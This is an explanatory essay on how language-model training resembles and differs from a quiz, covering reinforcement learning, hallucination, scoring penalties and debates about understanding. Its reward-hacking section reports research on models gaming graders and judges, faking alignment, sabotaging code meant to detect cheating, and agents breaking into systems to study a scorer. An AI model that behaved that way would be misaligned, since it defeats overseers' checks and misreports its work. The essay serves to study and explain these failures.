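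Training on scores may help more with tasks whose steps depend on one another. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a search tool and questions such as the nationality of a film's director, where the second search depends on the result of the first. With 64 attempts at each question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 questions and the original model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the original had not and failed one that the original had solved. A split at least this uneven would arise by chance about one time in five. After supervised fine-tuning on the same 200 training questions, the model solved only 73. *KARL* (2026) also reports gains at every number of attempts for agents that look up information.

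The results suggest that reinforcement learning mostly improves reliability on material that pretraining covered well, and can teach new combinations of existing skills when the model can only just solve the practice problems. Most of the experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so longer training of larger models could give different results. Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities also depends on what counts as an ability. For someone who asks a question once, a model that improves from one success in 1,000 attempts to nine in ten has gained an ability, even if the base model already had it as measured by pass@k at a large enough k.

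### Earning the score without doing the task

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. It can happen whenever the marking doesn't fully capture the task, because training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Leo Gao and colleagues demonstrated this in a 2023 paper. They used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. As they optimised answers against a smaller model, its scores kept rising, but the large model's scores eventually fell.

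Karpathy described an extreme case in the 2025 interview. A language model was judging solutions to mathematics problems, and the rewards suddenly jumped to almost perfect. The solutions began sensibly and then turned into a meaningless string of repeated letters, but the judge gave them full marks. Its training data had contained no such text, and its score was arbitrary. Developers can add the string to the judge's training data with a score of zero, but Karpathy expects the new judge to have other weak points. He told the story from memory and did not name the model.

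Marking the steps as well as the final answer leaves less room for reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues report that this reduced it in their arithmetic stories, where a program can supply every correct step. Few real tasks come with a full set of correct steps to mark against.

A model that learns to cheat on one kind of task can also start to misbehave in other ways. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported an experiment with programming tasks from the company's own training. They told a model how to pass the tests without solving the problems, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks where these tricks worked. At about the point in training when the model learned to use the tricks, it also began to misbehave in unrelated evaluations, for example by feigning agreement with its developers' aims and sabotaging code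 meant to detect cheating. Because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable tasks, the experiment doesn't measure how often ordinary training has this effect.

Later training on human preferences improved the model's behaviour in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained in longer tasks it carried out by itself. Changing the prompt during reinforcement learning to state that exploiting the tests was acceptable worked better. The model still exploited them, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. How much other misbehaviour the model learned therefore depended partly on whether the training text presented exploiting the tests as forbidden.

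## Where training resembles a quiz and where it does not

Every stage of training has a counterpart for each main part of a quiz, but the counterparts change from stage to stage.

| Part of the quiz | Pretraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | The text so far | A request and the reply so far | A whole task |
| Answer | A probability for every token | A probability for every token | A complete reply |
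| Answer key | The token the writer used next | The next token of the example reply | A checking program, or a reward model in place of a key |
| Mark | The loss on that token | The loss on that token | One reward for the entire reply |
| Correction | The right token becomes more probable | The right token becomes more probable | All tokens of the reply become more probable, or all less |
| Pupil | A network that starts with random parameters | The base model | Usually a fine-tuned model |

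The first two stages are like a quiz with a very long series of short questions and an answer key that covers all of them. Reinforcement learning is more like handing in an essay and getting back only a grade.

Training resembles a quiz in how the network learns. The network attempts an answer, and a program compares it with the answer key and corrects the network. Nobody writes rules of language into the network. A spelling rule such as "i before e, except after c" may well appear in the training text, but the training program treats it like any other text, as tokens to predict.

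### Retrieval practice

People also learn by answering questions, and not only because it shows them what they still need to study. In 2006, the psychologists Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke had students learn short passages on scientific topics. One group read a passage four times. Another read it once and then wrote down what they remembered three times, without seeing the passage again or hearing what they had missed. Five minutes later, the group that had only read recalled 83% of the ideas in the passage, and the group that had practiced recalling it remembered 71%. After a week, the reading group recalled 40% and the recall group 61%.

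Unlike a network, these students improved without an answer key. Recalling the material seems to have strengthened their memory. A network does not improve just by producing an answer, because its parameters change only after the answer is compared with the key. Pretraining also has no equivalent of the group that only read, since the network has to predict almost every token it reads.

### A mark that the network never receives

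A pupil who gets a test back can react to the mark and decide what to revise. In training, the mark goes to the program that computes the updates. The network's only inputs are tokens, and none of them indicates how its last prediction scored. The program changes the network's parameters, and the slightly different network then makes the next prediction.

The network also keeps no separate record of the question, its prediction or how accurate the prediction was. After an update on "Mary had a little lamb", it gives "lamb" a higher probability but has no memory of the update itself. If someone asks a chatbot which questions it got wrong in pretraining, it can draw on published descriptions of training but not on any memory of it.

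People also sometimes learn without remembering the practice. Brenda Milner's patient H.M., who could form almost no new memories of events, got better at tracing a star in a mirror without remembering that he had practised. Training can therefore still count as learning even though the network keeps no record of it, but the lack of a record makes training unlike sitting a quiz.

Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. A model that writes code may run the tests during its attempt and use the results for the rest of that attempt. The reward that follows still goes only to the training program.

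### What the answer key leaves out

In pretraining, the text serves as the answer key, including any mistakes the writers made. Suppose 80% of passages about goldfish memory repeat the myth that it lasts three seconds. Without other clues, the network's loss is lowest when it gives the myth a probability of 0.8. If the myth is common on joke pages and rare in encyclopaedias, the network can lower its loss further by using the kind of page to predict which claim will appear. That information would help separate truth from myth, but pretraining has not taught the network to favour the truth.

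A teacher who marks 17 × 24 = 398 as wrong may write in the margin that 17 × 4 is 68, not 58. Next-token training supplies the right token without an explanation, and a reward doesn't supply even the token. The network can learn why an answer is right only from patterns across many examples or from explanations in the training text, which it learns by predicting them like any other text.

The correction is far more detailed than a teacher's, though, because it sets the direction and size of the change to each of billions of parameters, while a teacher cannot adjust individual connections in a pupil's brain.

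### How many questions a child needs

Children learn to talk from far less language than a large model is trained on. BabyLM is a yearly contest to train language models on about as much text as a child encounters. Its organisers set the limit for "human-sized" data at 100 million words (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*). The smaller Olmo 3 model was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. If a word takes 1.5 tokens on average, that is 4 trillion words, or 40,000 times the contest's limit. For Qwen 3, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, the ratio is about 240,000.

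A large model uses much of this text to learn things besides how to talk, such as programming, law and dozens of languages. The contest therefore gives a fairer comparison, and children still do better. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed models from the contest and similar studies in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*. They found that models trained on child-sized amounts of text generally do worse than people on tests of grammar.

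Most of these tests use pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. People can judge a single sentence without seeing the alternative, which is harder. The probability of a sentence also depends heavily on its meaning, so this comparison is an imperfect measure of the model's grasp of grammar.

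Another advantage for the models is that they can go through the same text repeatedly. Contest rules allow about ten passes, or a billion words of reading in total. The organisers introduced this limit after the 2024 contest, where more computing was associated with better results. Gul and colleagues accept that a child might learn something more from a sentence by remembering it, but consider hundreds of repetitions implausible. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no justification for treating memories as repeated exposure. In their view, a child hears its input only once, so even with ten passes, the word count understates how much data the model gets.

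Making the training more like childhood has helped little. Using text that resembles what children hear has had mixed effects on the scores, and so has putting simple sentences before complex ones. In earlier contests, models could also learn from pictures or from exchanges with a second model that acted as a carer. According to Gul and colleagues, no entry with pictures beat the organisers' baseline models, and no entry with a second model beat the best text-only entries.

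Some winning entries contained little child-directed speech or none, so the contest has only partly tested how well such speech works. The results also leave open why children need so few words. Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that they are born with constraints on which grammars they consider. Children also see what people are talking about, ask for things, and get a response, and a count of words includes none of this.

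### Does a model aim at its score?

A pupil who gets full marks may love mathematics or may only want the prize, and nobody can tell which from the marks alone. The researcher Alex Turner made a related point about reinforcement learning in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, a program uses a number, the reward, to strengthen whatever computation produced the answer. This doesn't require the model to represent the reward, let alone pursue it, so training on rewards for correct sums could produce a system that does sums without seeking the reward.

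Two models with different aims can earn identical rewards. Suppose one model calculates 17 × 24, while another works out what the grader will accept. As long as the answer key is right, both answer 408 and the same update follows. Their answers differ only when the key is wrong. If the key lists 398, the first model still answers 408, while the second answers 398 if it can find out what the key lists.

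Turner's argument doesn't rule out the second kind of model. If graders make mistakes that a model can predict, attending to the grader earns more reward than attending to the task, and reinforcement learning will tend to strengthen that habit. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe models that attend to their graders. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that agents which had broken into another company's systems during an evaluation seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Agents may study a scorer for some other purpose, such as finishing an assigned task, so this evidence doesn't show that the score itself was the aim.

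Pretraining gives a model much less incentive to learn what a grader favors. The text already exists, so a prediction cannot change the correct answer or how strictly it is scored, and the model can improve its score only by predicting the text more accurately.

### Predicting every author

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argued in the 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that training on human writing does not limit a network to what the writers could do. A system needs an author's abilities to write like that author, but to predict all authors perfectly, it would have to do things that none of them can do.

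One of his examples is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes. The person who made the list chose the primes first and multiplied them, which is easy. A predictor reads the product first and has to find its factors, which is impractical for large numbers. Similarly, a scientist who reports a measurement has already seen the result, but the predictor has to infer it from the description of the experiment.

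The argument shows that the task can reward abilities beyond human ones, but not that training will produce them. A network that can't find a factor can spread its probability over the possible numbers, at the expense of a high loss on a few rare tokens. The researcher Jan Kulveit replied to Yudkowsky that brains are in much the same position. They also learn by predicting sensory input, and no person can fully predict the world that produces it. A learner can therefore be trained on an extremely demanding task and still have quite ordinary abilities.

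Being better at prediction also doesn't make a system a better writer, as GPT-2 showed.

### Why facts seen once lead to false statements

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The paper traces them to what pretraining rewards and how developers score the finished models, both of which resemble a quiz.

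The first part of the argument holds even if the training text contains no errors. Suppose the network has to complete a sentence that begins with an obscure person's name and "was born on". In the training text, a date nearly always comes next. If the network has never seen this person's birthday, it cannot infer the date from other patterns in the text, and the loss is lowest when it spreads the probability evenly over all 365 dates. When the network writes, the sampling procedure picks one of these dates, which is wrong 364 times out of 365. The sentence sounds confident because sentences that state birthdays usually do.

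How often this happens depends on how many birthdays the network has never seen, and the number that appear only once in the training text helps to estimate this. For example, a training text might contain 1,000 statements of birthdays, 200 of which are the only mention of that person's birthday. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't include that birthday. The chance is nearly the same for a new statement from the same source, so roughly 20% of new statements will be about birthdays that the network had no chance to learn. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing.

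Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about facts without any pattern. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once, m is the number of possible wrong answers and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, roughly how far the network's probabilities are from the true proportions overall. With s = 20%, 100 million statements and 364 wrong dates, the middle terms subtract about 2 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. In short, if 20% of birthdays occur once, expect errors on at least about 20%.

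Pretraining keeps the calibration error δ small, because if the network's probabilities were too high or too low overall, rescaling them would lower the loss. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid all errors, but it would have a large δ and predict text very badly.

The theorem is a special case of a link between writing and sorting. Mix true statements with an equal number of random false ones, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them, counting a statement as true if its probability is above a certain threshold. If there are far more possible false statements than true ones and δ is small, then

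error rate when writing ≥ about 2 × error rate when sorting

For facts that follow no pattern, sorting true statements from false ones may be little better than guessing, and a sorting error rate near 50% means a writing error rate near 100%. Spelling follows patterns that a network can learn, so sorting correct spellings from incorrect ones is easy and misspellings are rare.

Errors have causes besides rare facts. Across ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has only one. It made this error because the network receives tokens such as "EEP" instead of letters. Models also invent references to books and articles, although publications tend to appear in many places. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the later journal version, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest that neural networks store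 such details less reliably than a database does.

In his talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala called the preprint he co-wrote "entirely theoretical". Its theorem assumes that each fact can be stated in only one way and that users ask about facts as often as the training text mentions them. The journal version cites later experiments that largely confirm the link between errors and facts that appear only once in the training text. This link applies to base models, though, and later training can break it by teaching a model to withhold answers.

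### Are false statements inevitable?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) that no model can avoid hallucinating. One of their proofs numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer from the model with the same number, so every model is wrong at least once. Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this question correctly for every program, so any model that always answers yes or no must make mistakes.

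Both proofs depend on how they treat "I don't know". The first counts it as an error because it differs from the answer the proof defines as correct, and the second doesn't allow it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, rejects the claim that hallucination is inevitable, because a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that never hallucinates. It combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to any question these can't answer. No system can answer every question, but that doesn't explain why models so rarely reply "I don't know".

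### When guessing pays

The second part of the explanation is how benchmarks are marked. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If an answer has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. A model that answers "I don't know" to the other 40 scores 60, while one that guesses scores 64 on average, with 36 false answers. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair reply containing false statements.

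This happens with real models too. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. It ranks slightly above GPT-5-mini by accuracy, although GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors.

Benchmark scores don't change a model's parameters directly. They influence which models and training methods developers choose, so developers can end up favoring methods that produce more guessing. Reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards affects the parameters more directly. If a model makes four attempts at a question, and one is correct, two are wrong and one is "I don't know", GRPO gives "I don't know" the same negative score as a wrong answer. The model then becomes less likely to answer "I don't know".

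A penalty for wrong answers changes the best strategy. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "I don't know" earns 0, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p)L. This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 3, for example, answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%. The table shows the average score for answering at different levels of confidence.

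| Penalty | Answer only above | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

With a penalty of 1, the honest model in the earlier example still scores 60, while the guesser's score falls to 28. In the reinforcement learning example, a penalty of 3 would change the scores GRPO gives the four attempts to +1.26 for the correct one, +0.70 for "I don't know" and −0.98 for each wrong answer, so the model would become more likely to admit ignorance.

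Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, so that a model can adjust to it as a student does. If the penalty isn't stated, a benchmark's designers have to assume how serious an error is, and different users would judge that differently.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

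In the journal version, Kalai and colleagues tested the proposal on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

Under ordinary marking, this precaution lowered Gemini's accuracy from 71% to 61% and GPT-5's from 49% to 42%, because some of the withheld answers were right. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised Gemini's average score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30. The other two models showed the same pattern.

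All four models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each would have scored higher by answering "I don't know" to every question.

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, ran a stricter test on 12 versions of four small open models. When the prompt stated a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%. With this line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but it lowered the average by less than one percentage point. The models were responding to the explicit option to abstain and hardly at all to the threshold.

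Their decisions were also inconsistent. Without the added line, one version answered up to 40% of the questions in a way that no fixed level of confidence could explain, for example by declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one. The models might have had no usable estimate of their own confidence, so Moon supplied one. The prompt gave a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the threshold, so the model only had to compare two numbers. The average score was 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

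These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the largest ones. Larger models do seem to have some usable information about their own errors. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) let four reasoning models withdraw their answers on four question sets.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports that, in all 16 combinations, the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. The gap appeared both for models that were nearly always right and for models that were nearly always wrong.

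A separate program can also apply the threshold. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the result into a probability, and had the program withhold any answer whose probability was below the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, this worked better than instructing the model to answer or abstain. But when Moon worked out the conversion on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the instruction at a threshold of 75%. Training a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to follow thresholds didn't solve the problem either, because the model didn't consistently follow thresholds it had not practised with.

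Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people who use a chatbot rarely say how sure it should be before it answers. Outside the test, even a model that followed every stated threshold would therefore have to estimate how much a mistake would harm the user.

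## Does the way a model is trained settle whether it understands?

Teachers usually infer that a pupil who answers new questions well has understood the subject. Researchers disagree about whether the same inference works for a language model, and many of their arguments start from how models learn. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, cite a survey of 480 language researchers on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense", given enough data and computing. Of those who replied, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. Models have improved greatly since then, but *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the field as deeply divided.

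Better models alone may not end the dispute, because the two sides often mean different things by "understand".

### Four senses of "understand"

| Sense | What it would take for the word "coconut" |
|---|---|
| Using words correctly in new cases | Writing a sensible coconut recipe that nobody has written before |
| Grasping how facts hang together | Seeing that coconuts float, and that this helps explain why palms grow on remote islands |
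| Connecting words to things | Picking the coconut out of a bowl of fruit |
| Conscious comprehension | Experiencing the word as making sense |

These abilities don't always go together. A dog that fetches a ball on command connects a word to a thing but can't use the word in a sentence. A chemist can explain how electrons behave without being able to point to one. A proofreader whose mind is wandering can correct a whole page and take in none of it.

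Arguments often switch between senses of "understand". Mitchell and Krakauer report the objection that people know what a tickle is because they have bodies, whereas a model has never felt one. This is a good reason to deny that a model understands "tickle" in the fourth sense, and perhaps in the third. It has little bearing on whether the model can use the word correctly or explain why people can't tickle themselves.

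*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) holds that understanding language doesn't require consciousness, though others use the word "understanding" more strictly. Either way, describing a loss or a gradient doesn't show whether any experience accompanies the computation, so most of the arguments below concern the other three senses.

### Three tiers of connections

Beckmann and Queloz start from the second sense. They treat understanding as grasping connections and divide it into three tiers, according to what a network connects.

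1. Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the orange bridge in SF" have few words in common, but a network with this kind of understanding represents both with one feature.
2. State-of-the-world understanding connects features into facts, such as the bridge with its city and with the year it opened, 1937. It also includes keeping track of changes. If someone in a story moves a key from a drawer to a shelf, the network has to update the key's location.
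3. Principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. The small network that learned clock addition has this kind of understanding, on their view, because it replaced a table of sums with a procedure for adding angles.

For a number inside the network to count as a concept, Beckmann and Queloz also require that the network use it, so that changing the number changes the output in the appropriate way. It isn't enough for the number to rise whenever the bridge comes up, because any system that predicts text well will contain numbers that correlate with all sorts of things.

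They also distinguish crystallised understanding, which forms in training and then stays fixed, from fluid understanding, which means discovering a new principle while working on a problem. A network could understand clock addition perfectly in the crystallised sense and still fail to find the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle.

These tiers are one proposal among several. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the debate, points out that a language model can meet the conditions of some accounts of understanding but fail those that require a satisfactory internal model of the world. The tiers are useful because they are definite enough to check. They also make a network's internal organisation the deciding factor, which matters for the most common argument based on how models are trained.

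### "It only predicts words"

The argument runs as follows.

1. Training adjusts a language model only to predict the next token.
2. A system adjusted only for that purpose contains nothing but surface statistics, meaning facts about which words tend to occur near which.
3. Surface statistics are not understanding.
4. Therefore, language models don't understand.

The first premise is true of base models but not of finished assistants, because reinforcement learning scores whole answers. Many sceptics remain unconvinced. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes readers who accept this correction but reply that the later training stages are only additions to a machine that still basically predicts tokens.

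The second premise is the weak one, because it treats the goal of training as a description of what training produces. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) discuss a closely related argument, that models can't have beliefs, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. In their summary, *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, they call such arguments misguided, because systems often need to track the truth to achieve some other goal. For example, an animal that keeps track of where predators are is more likely to have offspring. Evolution selected brains for survival and reproduction, but people can also use them to do geometry.

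The network that learned clock addition is a more direct example. It switched methods while its objective and training sums stayed the same, so someone who knew only the objective could not have said which method it was using.

This reply removes one reason for thinking that models can't understand, but it doesn't show that any model does. Evolution also produced bacteria, which reproduce very successfully but can't do geometry. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

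The phrase "surface statistics" is also ambiguous. If it means counts of short word sequences, the second premise is false, because there are far too many possible sequences for a network to store a count for each. It could instead mean any regularity in text, but that includes grammar, geography and the rules of addition, so the third premise would need a defence. Mitchell and Krakauer ask, without answering, whether correlations on a large enough scale might produce abilities equivalent to human understanding, or amount to a new form of it.

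### The octopus

A stronger argument from training concerns the data rather than the objective. In 1990, Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown words. Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the difficulty of connecting such symbols to the things they represent.

Bender and Koller (2020) apply this idea to language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. They call the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, its form. They define meaning as a relation

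M ⊆ E × I

which is a set of pairs (e, i). Here e is an expression, such as "Open the window!", and i is a communicative intent that someone can use it to convey, such as the wish that the listener open a particular window. To understand an expression is to work out i from e. Their argument then has three premises.

1. Meaning links expressions to something outside language.
2. A model trained only on text receives only the expressions.
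3. Seeing one side of a relation is not enough to learn the relation.

It would follow that such a model can't learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at finding patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

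The octopus handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks how B's attempt went. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often sent in reply to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice. The octopus can't help. When Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 such a plea, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!"

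Current assistants give much better advice about bears, but their training text contains plenty of such advice and developers have trained most of them on more than text, so this doesn't refute the argument. However, Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained on form alone would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, and good answers to a wide range of new questions make that prediction less plausible.

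Defenders of the argument can maintain it even if models perform well, provided they give up the prediction that models will perform badly. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They suggest that accurate translation might then turn out not to require understanding. On this reading, no score could count against their argument, so it has to be judged by its premises.

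### Does meaning need a link to things?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the first premise. People understand "aphid-sized accordion", although no such thing exists. They also understand "postage stamp" without having considered everything that could be one. A country could print its stamps on glass or sell them only online. Something is a stamp, roughly, if people pay for it and attach it to a letter to get the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts, such as payment and delivery. For some words, a link to objects is also part of the meaning.

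By this standard, the octopus knows a good deal about coconuts. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew what water was made of. Those people lacked part of the concept, but the word still meant something to them.

They also dispute the third premise. Astronomers could work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon and planets because gravity produced those movements. Similarly, human concepts produced the text that models read, so it may contain enough clues to recover some of the relations between those concepts. Experiments are needed to find out how much a particular model has recovered.

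Relations alone can't supply the full meaning of some words, such as "left". A reader who knew only text could learn that the heart is slightly to the left, that most people write with their right hand, and that the British drive on the left, but not which side "left" is. Bender and Koller are right that something is missing here, though it is small enough that one labelled picture would supply it. Piantadosi and Hill cite work by Patel and Pavlick in which a few such examples were enough for language models to match the relations they had already learned to real ones.

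In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) instead accept that reference matters and argue that models already have it. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding: referring to things in the world, ties to perception and movement, relations among words, common ground between speakers, and ties to a store of knowledge. They consider the first the important one.

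In Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, what a model's internal state refers to depends on its history. A heart's function is to pump blood because hearts that pumped blood helped animals survive. In the same way, an internal state can acquire the function of representing coconuts if training preserved it because it carried information about coconuts. They think training on human feedback is especially likely to give states such functions. People who score answers can compare them with the world, so the world influences which internal states training strengthens.

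This influence is only as strong as the raters' checking, because a reward given only for confidence carries no information about coconuts. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that they are not arguing that models understand language, and that grounded internal states are probably not enough for understanding.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen suggest that a model's words might refer to things in the world because the people who wrote its training text used them that way. Someone who has heard only the name "Aristotle" can still ask about the philosopher, because the name reached them through a chain of earlier users. A model may have received its words through similar chains. Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker must also intend to use a name as others do, and a model may have no such intention.

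### The octopus and current models

Bender and Koller say that their second premise limits the argument to systems trained purely on form. They accept that a model could learn some meaning from text combined with pictures or records of successful communication. The octopus is a poor comparison for the many current models that train on images with captions, because a model that has learned to match photographs with descriptions can pick out the coconut.

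However, images don't automatically solve the problem, because a picture reaches the network as a list of numbers, just as text does. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore argue that training on pictures is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Pictures give the network a second source of information about coconuts, but an internal state still refers to coconuts because of the role it acquired in training.

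Training has changed most clearly in programming. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. They write that it would be unfair to train a model on all the Java code on GitHub and then ask it for a program's output, because code alone doesn't include the results of running it. They concede that some published code contains tests that pair inputs with outputs, but they count this as partial grounding, available only to a learner that can interpret such tests. Developers now run a model's programs during reinforcement learning, so the reward depends on what the code does. By Bender and Koller's definition, this training includes information about the meaning of programs.

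They also appeal to how children learn. Dutch children who chose to watch German television didn't pick up German from it, and toddlers learn words better when a carer names what they are both looking at. This is good evidence about what children need, but a network learns so differently, and from so much more text, that it may not need the same things.

### A room that answers in Chinese

John Searle's Chinese room argument, published in 1980, is about every computer program, however it was made. Searle imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room full of rule books. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes back answers that a native speaker would find perfect.

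1. The person follows the program and produces the right answers.
2. The person doesn't understand Chinese.
3. If the person doesn't come to understand Chinese by following the program, neither does anything else that merely follows it.

Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. Most critics accept the first two premises, at least for the sake of argument, and attack the third. Philosophers have three standard replies.

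The systems reply is that the person is part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. The reply also applies to a trained network. To compute one token with a 32-billion-parameter model, the person would do about 64 billion multiplications and additions, which would take about 2,000 years at one per second. The person would be doing the work of a processor chip, and nobody claims that the chip understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorise all the rules and do everything in their head, and would still not understand a word. Defenders say that the person's head would then contain a second system, whose understanding the person doesn't share.

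The robot reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the room lacks contact with the world, and that a program connected to cameras and mechanical arms could understand. This reply doesn't apply to a model that receives only text, but it does apply to models that process images or control equipment. Searle answered that a camera only sends more symbols into the room.

According to the brain simulator reply, a program that reproduced every nerve cell of a Chinese speaker would surely understand. This gives little support to the claim that language models understand, because they don't copy the workings of a brain.

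The dispute has lasted for decades because Searle's case rests on an intuition about what the room lacks. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Searle never explains what he means by understanding. The intuition is most convincing for conscious comprehension. It is less convincing for the second sense of understanding, because rule books that let someone answer any question about Chinese history would have to encode how the events are related.

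Searle's Chinese room argument can't show that the method of training matters. If the argument is right, no program understands, including one that learned from a lifetime of seeing and acting. If it is wrong, that is still no evidence that next-token prediction leads to understanding.

### A table of every conversation

In 1981, Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have written down a sensible reply to every possible conversation up to a certain length. The machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply. It would sound as intelligent as its programmers, yet all it does is look things up. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on the answers themselves.

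This is a strong argument against defining understanding as giving good answers, but it doesn't show that a language model resembles the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could build the table, and a real network can store only a tiny fraction of it. In 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used this kind of calculation to argue that a machine that passed a long enough conversation test could not have passed by memorising.

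A network that answers a wide range of new questions must therefore use the same parameters for many different answers. Those shared computations could be principles or thousands of rough rules that each work in a limited range of cases. Beckmann and Queloz think large models contain both, and they liken the recall of memorised text to Block's machine. The table argument is therefore a reason to look inside the network before drawing conclusions from its answers.

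### "It passes our exams"

Others argue in the opposite direction, from a model's results to its understanding.

1. The model scores as well on an exam as people who understand the subject.
2. People who score that well nearly always understand it.
3. Therefore, the model understands it.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the second premise is about people. An exam is valid for a group if its scores indicate what the examiner wants to know about members of that group. Law students can't memorise the answers to everything that might come up, so the practical way for them to pass is to study the subject. That is why an examiner can use 50 questions to judge how well they know a whole field.

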